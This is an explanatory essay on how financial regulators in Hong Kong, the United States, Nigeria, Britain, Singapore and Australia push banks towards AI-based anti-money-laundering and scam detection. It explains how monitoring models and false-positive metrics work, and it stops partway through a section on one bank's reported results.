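# Regulators That Push Firms to Adopt AI, and What the Pressure Does to Safety

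## How supervision and financial-crime detection work

In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, sent them a circular titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*. HKMA asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether AI could help them spot money laundering, draw up a plan based on the result, and submit both, signed off by the board, by the end of March 2025. It told them to "give due consideration" to adopting AI but did not order them to use it.

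Money laundering is the movement of criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until the money looks legitimate. Anti-money-laundering (AML) law requires banks and some other firms to know their customers, monitor transactions and report suspected laundering or terrorist financing. A supervisor is the public body that examines those firms and can order changes or bring penalties. Supervisors often use technology-neutral rules, which set the required result and let the firm choose the tool. Some supervisors now also apply adoption pressure, meaning any official act that leaves a firm worse off for not using AI. Praise for using AI or a demand for an adoption plan can have this effect. The strongest form is an adoption mandate, a binding requirement to use a technology or a class of technology.

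### From a payment to a police file

Suppose a nineteen-year-old student opens a bank account in Hong Kong. In her customer profile, the bank records her occupation, her income and the activity it expects, perhaps an allowance of a few thousand dollars a month. Eight months later, eleven strangers pay a total of HK$240,000 into the account in one afternoon, and nearly all of it leaves for two other banks within an hour. The pattern fits a mule account, which its holder lends or sells to criminals so that they can move stolen money. It also fits, though less well, a student collecting money for a group trip.

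Transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments and accounts, produces alerts for analysts at the bank to review. In its guidance paper *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023), HKMA expects the analyst to check the customer's profile and any earlier alerts. The analyst may also search public sources and ask the customer what the money was for. A simple answer is not enough to close the alert if it doesn't adequately explain the payments. Asking about the payments may warn a suspect that a report is coming, which is known as tipping off. Larger banks usually split the review between one team that takes the first look and another that handles the harder cases. Whatever the analysts decide, HKMA expects a written reason that fits the particular customer, and it warns banks to be careful with pre-written answers.

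If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which Hong Kong calls a suspicious transaction report. The report records a suspicion and does not prove an offence. It goes to the Joint Financial Intelligence Unit (JFIU), whose officers assess reports and pass intelligence to the police, customs or the anti-corruption commission. Those agencies can trace assets and seek to have them frozen or confiscated. There is no minimum amount for reporting, as JFIU (2025) pointed out in a seminar for the insurance industry.

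JFIU received 57,130 reports in 2020 and 190,636 in 2025, and banks filed 164,844 of the 2025 reports, according to Wong (2026), in *Feedback on suspicious transaction reports (STRs) and money laundering trend*. In the United States, the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN counted 4.8 million in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

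Banks mostly don't learn what happens after they file a report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report named after the main American AML statute, that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected a case. FinCEN therefore could not give banks comprehensive feedback. The Justice Department has since carried out GAO's two recommendations on better statistics, and in March 2025 the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency started a scheme to give banks feedback on their filings. In Hong Kong, Wong advised banks in March 2026 on how to write a report, telling them to name the suspected crime, list all the subject's accounts and attach transactions in a usable format. Hong Kong's banks and police also exchange information through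 a joint taskforce about accounts linked to crimes under investigation, according to HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). A bank can learn from this that an account is tied to crime, but that falls well short of feedback on each report it has filed.

The IRS (2026) does publish some results from its investigations. Almost 89% of those it ran in fiscal 2025 had a Bank Secrecy Act filing associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one, so a filing more often adds to a case than starts one. (The filings include routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000 as well as reports of suspicion.) Because these figures are shares of investigations, a bank cannot use them to work out what share of its own reports were right. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the whole reporting regime, accuses FinCEN of still withholding data that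 the law requires it to share. The supervisor can inspect the alerts, the files and the reasons for closing them, which lets it judge the process in some detail, but it knows no more than the bank about how many launderers went unnoticed.

### How a rule and a learned model each raise an alert

A fixed rule compares a few quantities with limits that somebody has chosen. The bank first sorts customers into segments, such as students or small companies, and then sets limits for each. When HKMA reviewed banks' systems for *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), it found that they commonly placed the limit at a percentile of past transactions, or at a certain number of standard deviations above the mean:

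threshold = mean + k × standard deviation

If students receive HK$2,000 a week on average, with a standard deviation of HK$3,000, and the bank sets k at 3, the threshold is HK$11,000. The student's HK$240,000 triggers an alert, but so would a parent's payment of a year's tuition. Eleven strangers could send HK$900 each without triggering one, because the total would be only HK$9,900. Criminals exploit such limits. Guy Ficco, who heads the US tax investigators, said that people deliberately structure transactions to avoid detection under the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. Banks can test a threshold by moving it up and down and examining the cases on either side, but the rule still checks only for what its author wrote into it.

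To build a learned model, staff assemble past cases and their outcomes instead of writing a separate limit for each quantity. A training procedure then adjusts the weights of many inputs until suspicious cases tend to score high and harmless ones low. The model gives each new case a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the bank sets the alert threshold on that score rather than on an amount of money. HKMA's annex to the 2024 circular, *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024), lists the usual inputs, including the customer's profile and transactions, earlier alerts and their reviews, past suspicious activity reports, and intelligence from police and other banks. For the student, the model might combine the number of new payers, the minutes between money in and money out, and a counterparty who appears in older cases, none of which has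 to be extreme by itself. The drawback is that an analyst can no longer find the reason for an alert by reading the rule that raised it.

*Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the journal of the Hong Kong Institute of Bankers (HKIB), describes a bank that trained its model on a year of past alerts and the outcomes of their review, then spent six months testing and refining it. Those outcomes were the bank's own judgements, and banks seldom hear what became of their reports. A model trained this way therefore mostly reproduces what analysts found suspicious, which only partly overlaps with actual crime. If the analysts habitually cleared some type of laundering, the model will probably give it a low score too. HKMA cautions that models built on past data may cope poorly with new threats, although it also argues in an annex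 that retraining a model can be much faster than writing and tuning a new rule.

A model's position in the process also affects what it can catch. Some banks use it to rank alerts that their rules have already produced. In HKMA's 2024 review, one bank's system automatically dismissed low-scoring alerts, and staff checked a sample. A model used this way can save a lot of work and bring serious cases forward, but it cannot find customers the rules never flagged, and it may dismiss some they did flag. A model that scores customers directly can find cases the rules missed. One regional bank in HKMA's 2026 collection uses both arrangements and keeps its older monitoring system running alongside them.

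Scoring of this kind is machine learning in a fairly narrow sense, in which the output is a number. Generative AI produces text, and in AML work it typically summarises a case or drafts the narrative of a report after another system has raised the alert. An agent is software that carries out several steps of an investigation itself. The consultancy KPMG (2026) lists four such steps: sorting alerts, collecting context from inside and outside the bank, drafting the analyst's narrative and passing on cases that need human judgement. The three tools make different errors. A scoring model can rank a launderer too low, a text generator can put a false statement into an otherwise sound file, and an agent can skip a source that would have changed the result. As of June 2026, HKMA found that banks were using agents largely for efficiency and that few had put autonomous ones into core detection.

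### Recall, precision and false positives

In a simple example, a bank has ten customers, three of whom are laundering money. Its system flags two of the launderers and two honest customers. The system's recall, the share of criminal cases that it flags, is two out of three, or 67%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are criminal, is two out of four, or 50%. The two honest customers it flagged are false positives, and the launderer it missed is a false negative. If the bank lowers the cut-off so that the system flags seven customers, including all three launderers, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 43%, because four of the seven are false positives.

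Real launderers are much rarer than three in ten, and rarity alone lowers precision. If 100 of 100,000 customers launder money, a system that flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else produces 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Its recall is 90% and its precision about 8%, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts waste an analyst's time. This is why banks complain so much about false positives, and why a tool that removes them is attractive even if it catches no additional launderers.

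Banks can measure only part of how well their detection works. They track the number of alerts, the proportion that analysts close as false, and the proportion that end in a suspicious activity report. The last figure only roughly approximates precision, because a report is itself only a suspicion. Banks have no comparable estimate of recall, because calculating it would require knowing about the launderers whom nobody flagged. Investigating a sample of customers just below the alert cut-off gives only a limited indication. A bank can also reduce false positives by raising the cut-off, so a fall in false positives is weak evidence of better detection unless recall has held up.

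### What a supervisor can do to a bank

The mildest instrument is guidance, a circular or paper in which the supervisor describes practices it would like to see. Examination puts more pressure on firms. Examiners read policies and files, test transactions and write up deficiencies, which management then has to answer for. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, for example, directs US bank examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file a report. It is part of the examination manual from the FFIEC, the council through which US banking regulators coordinate their examinations. Supervisors can go further than findings by issuing formal orders to change something or by imposing fines.

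Regulators use some of these tools far more often than others. American agencies cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act each year in fiscal 2015 to 2018, according to GAO figures in RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Only a small percentage of those violations involved weaknesses in a bank's AML programme that could require the agency to take formal enforcement action. Large fines are rare but can be enormous. FinCEN lists three civil penalties for fiscal 2025, including one against TD Bank, and they total over $1.3 billion.

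Guidance is formally the weakest of these instruments, but banks have good reasons to treat it almost as a rule. HKMA's 2023 guidance paper is not part of its main AML guideline, but it says HKMA "expects" banks to consider the practices it describes, where appropriate. HKMA (2024), a circular issued in February, "encouraged" banks to consider what an annex meant for their systems, including their use of compliance technology, and said HKMA would discuss follow-up actions with each bank. A bank that declines will eventually have to explain why to its examiner. It can also estimate the cost of following the advice much more easily than the risk of an adverse finding if it doesn't.

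Guidance can also remain in place after senior regulators change their minds. In October 2025 US regulators answered common questions about suspicious activity reports, including one about documenting decisions not to file. The NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, said the answers "do not alter existing BSA legal or regulatory requirements". KPMG noted that the examiners' manual had not yet been updated to match, so a cautious compliance officer would presumably keep documenting those decisions.

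Lawyers have read the Hong Kong circular of September 2024 in different ways. The article in HKIB's journal says HKMA "encouraged" the feasibility study and stresses that there is no absolute requirement to automate transaction monitoring, though it predicts that AI will become the industry standard. Gibson Dunn, an international law firm, told its clients that the circular was "requiring" banks to act. Both readings have some basis in the text, because HKMA attached a deadline and a board signature to the study and the plan but left each bank to decide whether to use AI. The readings of two law firms are weak evidence of how banks in general respond.

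Under technology-neutral supervision, a bank that catches launderers with well-tuned fixed rules should pass its examination, and a bank whose AI misses them should fail. But if the supervisor has publicly favoured AI, the first bank has to defend its choice of tool as well as its results, and in criticising the second, the supervisor may have to criticise something it recommended. The question is how a supervisor's preference for a particular technology affects the firm and the people its controls are supposed to protect.

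## How regulators press firms to adopt AI

How hard a regulator pushes depends largely on what happens to a firm that declines to adopt AI. In Hong Kong, a large bank has to explain that decision to its supervisor. Under a proposed US rule, a bank without AI would have one less argument in its favour if regulators were considering action against it. In Nigeria, a bank or payment firm without automated monitoring will be in breach of the rules from 2027 or 2028, though the monitoring doesn't have to use AI. Britain, Singapore and Australia have instead made firms financially liable for some scams. Those firms can mostly choose their own tools, but they pay more when fraud gets through.

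### Hong Kong: a plan with the board's signature

Raymond Chan, HKMA's executive director for enforcement and AML, signed the September 2024 circular, so the official who recommends AI to banks also helps penalise those with weak controls. In the circular, HKMA told banks that AI-based monitoring systems "have proved to be more effective and efficient" than the rules-based systems in common use. A bank that concluded the opposite from its own study would be contradicting its supervisor in writing, with its directors' approval.

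HKMA wanted the study to start from the bank's current exposure to money laundering and how it might change. The plan had to address practical obstacles, such as a lack of the data a model needs. HKMA said it would settle the exact timing and format with each bank. It sent the letter to every bank in the city but asked for the study only from those with "significant operations" there. It did not define that phrase in the letter, but a small foreign branch could probably take no action.

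A bank that skipped the study would be ignoring a direct request from the regulator that licenses it. Doing the study and then deciding against AI is much safer, because HKMA asked only for "due consideration". The circular names no penalty in either case, but it also doesn't say what a bank should do if it decides against AI. Because HKMA wanted a plan as well as a study, a sceptical bank would presumably have submitted a minimal plan, with a small trial and a distant date, rather than refusing outright.

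The larger change is that, since the 2024 circular, banks have had to justify keeping their fixed rules as well as replacing them. One global bank in HKMA's 2026 collection began piloting AI-based detection around 2021 and, according to HKMA, had to show several regulators that the new system would detect risk at least as well as the old one. Now, if a bank keeps its fixed rules and later misses a laundering network, examiners will be able to read a paper showing that its board considered AI and rejected it.

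HKMA also made adoption easier, which takes away some of the excuses of reluctant banks. It promised a forum where banks and technology firms would share their experience, and a dedicated team, backed by an outside consultant, to give technical guidance. Banks could reach the team through HKMA's existing sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new technology. A digital bank later used a similar sandbox for generative AI to build a tool that looks for suspicious faces and backgrounds in photographs customers submit when opening accounts. The bank started in June 2025 and had a first version in live use within three months. HKMA reported that the bank found the sandbox invaluable for winning internal support and funding.

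HKMA had been promoting "regtech", technology that firms use to comply with regulation, for years before its 2024 circular. On its website, it calls promoting regtech adoption one of its "key supervisory focuses". The page lists circulars and reports going back to February 2019, and four sessions of a regtech laboratory between November 2021 and June 2023. A bank's compliance staff would have read the 2024 circular as the latest step in a long campaign, and might reasonably have expected the next one to be firmer.

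HKMA reported the results in a circular on 19 November 2025, which HSF Kramer's *FinTech roundup 21 Nov 2025* (2025) described as an update on its planned support. The most detailed summary is *Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025), which the Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh LLP produced with its own AI tool. According to the summary, 48 banks had assessed the feasibility of AI. Over 30% had already adopted it for AML monitoring, and HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 24 months, or 12 to 24 months according to another passage in the summary. If the percentages refer to the 48 banks, about 15 had adopted AI and about 39 would have done so by November 2027 at the latest.

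The forecast is weak evidence of what banks would have done on their own. Some had adopted AI before the circular, as HKMA acknowledged at the time, and others may have been planning to. The rest were describing their intentions to a supervisor that had just told them AI worked better. The headline share also presumably includes very different projects. Timothy Loh LLP distinguishes banks that restructure their data and then replace their rules-based systems entirely from banks that start with one or two uses, such as ranking alerts. A bank that only ranks the alerts its old rules produce has changed much less about what it can detect.

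In June 2026 HKMA went further, though two documents differ on how far. In the report, HKMA said that "standing still is not an option" and called static rule sets increasingly insufficient. It said it was tracking each bank's plan and that boards and senior management "are expected to demonstrate progress across these supervisory priorities" over the next 24 months, to about June 2028. The priorities are measurable improvements in managing financial crime, AI governance shared between business and control staff, a move away from rule-based monitoring, and collaboration with other institutions.

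The circular that accompanied the report, HKMA's *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), is much milder. In it, Chan asked banks only to keep their plans under review and to report progress and new uses "when called for". He also wrote the report's foreword, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a disagreement between departments. A lawyer would probably treat the circular as the instruction and the report as a statement of ambition, but an examiner who had read both might not separate them so clearly.

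HKMA asked each bank to make progress against its own plan. A bank that promised little in March 2025 therefore has little to deliver, at least on paper. If a bank promised a lot to please its supervisor, HKMA can now check its progress on what began as a voluntary project. A bank that wants to go slowly can also cite HKMA's statements in the report that automation should not be pursued for its own sake, that rules would remain as one layer among others, and that boards should expect evidence of better detection. The bank would have a decent answer if it could show that its tuned rules detect as much as its competitors' models, though such evidence is hard to get.

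Meanwhile, what regulators expect is changing. The HKMA was due to hold a workshop on AI agents the day after the June circular. A bank that had just finished installing a scoring model could find that its supervisor now wanted to discuss something else.

### The United States: credit when something has gone wrong

The American proposal would not require banks to do anything about AI in advance. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for the anti-money-laundering programmes of banks, casinos, insurers and several other kinds of firm, and a policy on when regulators should act against banks. The part about AI is in the enforcement policy, so it applies only to banks.

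The policy separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. Writing suitable procedures, such as a yearly review of every high-risk customer, is part of establishing a bank's programme, and carrying out those reviews is part of maintaining it. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), if a bank has properly established its programme, the agency generally would not bring an enforcement action unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The same threshold would apply to significant supervisory actions by FinCEN or by agencies acting on its behalf. A few missed reviews would normally fall below this threshold, but a bank whose programme was badly designed from the start would not get this protection.

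FinCEN's director would weigh several factors when deciding whether to act, including how useful the bank's information had been to law enforcement and whether the bank uses "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its programme. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the proposed wording, which refers to innovative activities "producing demonstrable outputs" that are evidence of effectiveness. The examples given are AI, federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the underlying data) and "other advanced monitoring tools". A bank would therefore need to show results, not just buy an AI product, and could in principle earn credit with an advanced tool that isn't AI.

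It is less clear what would count as a result. A bank can show that its model produced fewer false positives or that investigators closed cases faster, but it has no comparable figure for recall, the share of illicit activity the model catches. It also seldom hears which of its reports helped the police. Unless the final rule is more specific, banks may tend to get credit for the results they can measure.

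The director's view could also affect cases that other agencies start. The full text of the proposal, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would require a federal banking regulator using authority delegated by FinCEN to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a significant supervisory action, except in urgent cases. FinCEN could then examine the underlying information and comment. The regulator would have to consider the comments but could reject them. So a bank might benefit from its use of AI even if its ordinary examiners were unimpressed.

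A bank that declines to use AI would not break any rule. It would lose a possible mitigating factor, which matters only if regulators are already considering action against it. For most banks in most years, that factor is worth almost nothing. But fines for a large bank with a troubled programme can be so big that even a modest improvement in its position could save it a lot of money.

Other parts of the proposal protect a bank that prefers its existing system. FinCEN believes that financial institutions know their customers and risks better than the government does, and it would give them wide discretion over where to put their resources. It also says that examiners and auditors should not substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's. Criticising a well-performing rules-based system merely because it was old would be hard to reconcile with that. Hong Kong's supervisor asks every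 significant bank to consider a particular technology, whereas FinCEN would leave the choice to the bank and raise technology only when considering punishment.

The higher threshold for enforcement may encourage adoption more than the credit does. New systems tend to produce isolated faults while staff are learning to use them, and the proposal would make a trial less risky because an isolated fault in a sound programme would not normally lead to significant action. FinCEN has tried to stop banks from relying on this too heavily by warning against "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements but fail to detect crime. In its example, a bank keeps treating a new type of customer as low risk after its testing shows that they are high risk. FinCEN would not consider that programme reasonably designed, so the bank would lose the benefit of the threshold.

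Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026) told the law firm's clients that FinCEN's proposal encourages institutions to consider machine learning and generative AI. *FinCEN's AI signal is reshaping AML compliance now*, in the trade publication RegTech Analyst, went further. It accepted that FinCEN was not giving innovation "a free pass", but argued that keeping manual processes because they are familiar is now the weaker option in many cases. The enforcement factors do not count a lack of AI against a bank, though the advice may be commercially sound.

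By late October 2026 the proposal had not become a rule. The public could comment until 9 June. In August, the accountancy firm BDO (2026) noted that FinCEN had set no target date for a final version and that institutions would have about twelve months to comply once it appeared. On 26 October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' texts as proposals. In June, Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reported on a letter from two Republicans, Warren Davidson and French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee. The letter urged FinCEN to adopt a final rule that fully empowers institutions to use AI throughout their programmes. Although the headline could suggest otherwise, FinCEN had not yet issued a final rule.

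The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the NCUA issued a joint proposal to match FinCEN's, and the Federal Reserve published its own on 7 July. The Federal Reserve's proposal matches the others on the "significant or systemic" threshold, and Morrison Foerster treats it as closing the gap between the agencies. But BDO points out that it leaves out the duty to notify and consult FinCEN before acting. Consultation is how the FinCEN director's opinion of a bank's AI would reach another regulator's case, so the omission could make the credit less valuable to banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. FinCEN's own rule might still bind the Federal Reserve when it uses delegated authority, which won't be clear until the rules are final.

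### Nigeria: compulsory automation, optional AI

The Nigerian measure already binds firms. On 10 March 2026 the Central Bank of Nigeria published *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026), which requires banks, mobile money operators, money transfer firms and payment companies to operate an automated AML system. Deposit money banks, which are ordinary commercial banks, have 18 months to comply fully, and other institutions have 24. Templars' *Automated AML Solutions in Nigeria* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calculates the deadlines as 10 September 2027 and 10 March 2028. The bank's earlier draft, *Exposure of Draft Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solutions* (2025), would have given firms 12 months.

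Besides raising alerts, the required system must verify customers, rate their risk, screen them against sanctions lists, monitor transactions, manage investigations, produce reports and keep a record that nobody can alter. It must also compare each transaction with what the firm knows about the customer. In the case of the student with HK$240,000 in her account, a system that used only payment data, and not her occupation or expected income, would fail the standards however sophisticated its model was.

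The requirements make AI optional. Firms may use AI and machine learning "where suitable" to improve their alerts, and the software that matches names against watchlists "may include" AI techniques. Firms that use AI must also have people independent of the model's builders validate it at least once a year, and the system must show which factors led to an alert. A firm with simple business could reasonably conclude that fixed rules are the cheaper way to comply. But some of the other requirements, such as mapping links between related parties and adjusting a customer's risk rating as behaviour changes, seem easier to meet with a learned model, at least for a large bank.

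Three weeks later, the Central Bank of Nigeria clarified its position in *Implementation of the Baseline Standards for Automated AML/CFT/CPF Solutions* (2026). It described a growing risk that people would misinterpret its expectations, particularly where they framed compliance in terms of vendors' products. It said the standards are technology neutral and "do not mandate the use of artificial intelligence or any specific technology". Firms may use rules-based systems, machine learning or a mixture of the two if they meet the requirements, but an advanced system without proper governance is not acceptable.

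The standards, however, require every institution to operate an automated system, and the guidance does not replace them. The guidance itself rules out purely manual processes that "do not ensure consistency, auditability, and timely detection", which on its own might allow a tiny institution to check every transaction by hand if it documented the checks well. The safer reading of the two together is that a firm can choose how sophisticated its automation is but must have some. The Nigerian measure therefore mandates automation but is, at least formally, neutral about AI.

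Firms had until 10 June 2026 to submit implementation plans on a twelve-part template. Each firm has to classify its current arrangements as manual, semi-automated or automated, attach diagrams of its systems, name the people responsible and have a senior officer sign a declaration. The central bank treats a blank field in the main table as non-compliance. Firms must also give current and target figures for the number of alerts, the rate of false positives, the time investigations take and the "STR conversion rate", presumably the share of alerts that end in a suspicious transaction report. They do not have to estimate how much laundering their systems miss. The template includes a question about how firms will reduce noise "without weakening detection", but a firm could make the compulsory figures look better by raising its thresholds to produce fewer alerts.

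If a firm refuses to automate, the central bank can order it to fix the problem, impose administrative sanctions and financial penalties, and sanction the individuals responsible. A licence applicant has to show that it complies or has a credible plan to do so. The main relief is proportionality, since the central bank expects less sophistication from a small, simple institution than from a large bank. Firms may also share a system if the central bank approves in advance, and can mark a requirement in the template as not applicable if they justify it.

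Coverage of the standards shows how permission to use AI can start to look like a duty. The technology news site TechCabal ran the headline *Nigeria's CBN writes AI into its anti-money laundering rules* and called it a historic first. The article is more careful and correctly reports that the compulsory element is automation, but it presents the standards' "may include" and "where suitable" as the central bank encouraging AI techniques. Vendors had a more direct interest in a strict reading. The day after publication, *CBN Issues Baseline Standards for Automated AML Solutions* (Akiode, 2026), a post on the website of the compliance software company Youverify, described a framework that "mandates full automation".

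The standards accept semi-automated onboarding of customers but restrict the automatic closing of alerts. A system may close an alert without human review only if the customer is rated low risk and that rating has not recently changed, there are no other unresolved alerts or open cases, and the decision draws on both the transaction and up-to-date customer information. An approved and documented rule must also have generated the alert. Firms that allow automatic closing must notify the central bank and test afterwards whether this has caused them to miss suspicious activity.

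Neither TechCabal nor Akiode wrote outright that firms must use AI, but the central bank thought the drift towards that reading serious enough to correct, and it singled out vendors who advertised their products as "fully compliant". It certifies no product and does not recognise such claims, because it judges compliance by how an institution has set up and governs its system. A compliance officer with eighteen months to install a system may still find the vendor's claim persuasive, especially if competitors are buying. The central bank did not write this pressure into its rules and can only partly withdraw it.

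The original documents were somewhat unclear about whether AML transaction monitoring must work in real time. In the covering circular, the central bank referred to detecting and reporting suspicious transactions "in real time", and Templars told clients that their systems must work in real time or near real time. One passage of the standards, however, requires this of fraud controls but not of AML transaction monitoring. For a small institution, a real-time requirement could mean a much more expensive system.

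### Making firms pay for scams

A government can also make weak detection more expensive and let firms decide how to respond. Britain did this in October 2024 for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Under rules from the Payment Systems Regulator, the victim's bank or payment firm must normally refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and can then recover half of the refund from the firm that received the transfer. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and charities that pay through the Faster Payments system. The victim's firm can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

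The receiving firm's share matters for money laundering because the account that receives a scam payment is often a mule account. Before the change, a bank that missed such an account might face criticism from its supervisor, but it had much less reason to expect to pay the victim's bank. Suppose victims send £2 million a year to accounts at one British bank and recover all of it. The receiving bank owes half, or £1 million. If a better model stopped 30% of those payments, the bank would save £300,000 a year in refunds. It would want the model as long as the software, the staff and the complaints about wrongly delayed payments cost less than that.

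That calculation favours AI only if AI works better for the money. A bank could get the same saving from improved rules, slower payments or stricter checks on new customers, and it would owe the refund whichever tool failed. The British measure is the closest of those described here to technology-neutral supervision, but it is biased towards blocking payments. The bank bears its share of the loss from a missed scam, while much of the harm from a wrongly blocked payment falls on the customer trying to pay a builder or a landlord. A bank may therefore accept more false positives than its customers would like.

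Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, pushes firms towards specific controls by making them liable for some scam losses. It applies to phishing scams in which criminals use a fake website or message to get a customer's login details and then make payments the customer did not authorise. A bank that has neglected one of its listed duties bears the loss. If the bank has met its duties but the telecoms company has not, the telecoms company pays. If both have met theirs, the customer gets no payout under the framework. The banks' duties include a 12-hour pause after a customer activates a new digital security token, real-time alerts, a way for customers to freeze their own accounts, and, since June 2025, real-time surveillance for accounts being rapidly drained.

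Under Singapore's framework, a bank that detects scams very well could still owe a refund if it lacked one required alert, while a bank with mediocre detection might owe nothing if all its required controls were in place. Banks therefore have a strong reason to install automated surveillance but less reason to make it better than the guidelines require. British banks have a reason to keep improving their detection as long as scams get through, because they cannot avoid a valid claim by proving that their controls were good.

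Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which parliament passed in February 2025, sets a broader standard. Businesses in sectors that the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government intended to designate banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms. The largest penalties exceed A$50 million. Customers can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties but, unlike in Britain, refunds are not automatic. The Act does not require firms to use AI, but what counts as reasonable may change as more of them adopt it. A bank that relies only on fixed rules to detect scams could find its position harder to defend in five years than it is today, even if the Act is not amended.

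The table compares the formal terms of each measure. It leaves out informal consequences, such as a difficult meeting with an examiner, which may influence a bank as much as the legal ones.

| Instrument | Legal force | Deadline | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong: study and plan for AI in AML monitoring | Supervisory circular with no stated penalty | Plan by end of March 2025; progress expected over the 24 months from June 2026 | Do the study, then justify limited use or none |
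| United States: credit for AI in enforcement decisions | Proposal, with no final rule by late October 2026 | None yet; about 12 months to comply after a final rule | Keep the existing tools and forgo the credit |
| Nigeria: automated AML system | Binding, with sanctions on firms and individuals | 10 September 2027 for deposit money banks; 10 March 2028 for others | No exemption from automation, but rules-based systems qualify and small firms can do less |
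| Britain: refunds for authorised push payment fraud | Binding payment rules | In force since October 2024 | Use any tool; refuse a claim only on limited grounds |
| Singapore: shared responsibility for phishing losses | Official guidelines on who bears the loss | In effect since December 2024; surveillance duty since June 2025 | Meet every listed duty |
| Australia: duty to act against scams | Act of parliament with civil penalties | Depends on when the government designates a sector | Take reasonable steps with any suitable tool |

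## Does AI catch more crime? The case for requiring it

HKMA and the US Treasury both argue that a bank that keeps its old controls becomes less safe over time. In its June 2026 report, HKMA said that fraud networks adapt quickly, AI-driven scams are harder to detect, and synthetic identities could defeat existing checks on new customers. Banks also have more to monitor. Transactions on Hong Kong's instant payment system more than tripled in four years, and customers opened 74% of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025.

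Fixed rules cope badly with these conditions. In its 2024 annex, HKMA pointed out that they mostly cover transactions within a set period, such as a day or a month, and ignore earlier activity and other information about the customer. They also produce far more alerts than analysts can properly review. An analyst checking a parent's tuition payment has less time to investigate a mule account, so false alerts can cause a bank to miss crime as well as waste money. HKMA's Raymond Chan warned that banks which fail to adapt will be "overwhelmed by threats and noise". HKMA adds that honest customers would benefit too, because a bank that can tell risky customers from safe ones has less reason to turn away a whole category of business.

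The US Treasury has extended the argument to the whole financial system. In spring 2026 it held four roundtables on AI with staff of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body where the main US financial regulators look for threats to the system. In *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said policy was moving towards an approach that "recognizes failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk". Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, said that when institutions cannot deploy tools that improve fraud detection, the system becomes "less efficient and less secure". When the series ended in May, she said in *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) that reluctance to innovate could itself become a risk to financial stability.

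Neither announcement requires banks to do anything, and neither contains any data. The US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), a summary of the first roundtable, reports that participants made the same claim about firms that fail to adopt AI. This was the participants' opinion, not a finding by FSOC. They included banks and technology firms, and some also wanted changes to the rules on testing models. Skinner, too, was talking mainly about banks that regulation prevents or discourages from using AI. Her point is a good reason to remove obstacles, but it doesn't yet justify pressing a bank that could use AI and has decided not to.

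The best justification for that pressure is that a bank bears only part of the harm when it misses a launderer. The victims may be customers of other banks, and criminals can move to whichever bank has the weakest controls. A bank that compares the price of a model only with its own savings will therefore tend to spend too little on detection, and a supervisor can correct this. But the same argument applies to any control that works, so it supports pressure to adopt AI in particular only if AI catches more crime than the bank could by spending the money elsewhere.

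### What the Hong Kong banks reported

HKMA's June 2026 report describes four banks and gives results for three of them. The figures appear to come from the banks, and HKMA doesn't mention checking them. It published the cases to encourage adoption and included no bank whose project had failed.

The global bank in the first case is almost certainly HSBC. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* gives the same headline figures for a system with the same name, Dynamic Risk Assessment, which the bank developed with Google. According to the HKMA, the system cut false positives by 60%, detected two to four times as much suspicious activity and made investigations about 50% faster.

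The first two figures go back at least to November 2023, when an HSBC executive published them on Google's website. In a footnote to *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, May (2023) explained that the bank had compared the twelve months after the system went live with the twelve months before. HSBC adjusted for seasonal changes and left out the first month, when a backlog of detections might have distorted the result. That is more care than most corporate claims receive, but HSBC had no control group of similar customers still monitored under the old rules over the same months, so anything else that changed between the two years could have affected the result. For British retail customers, who moved to the new system in the second half of 2021, the earlier year would have included pandemic lockdowns.

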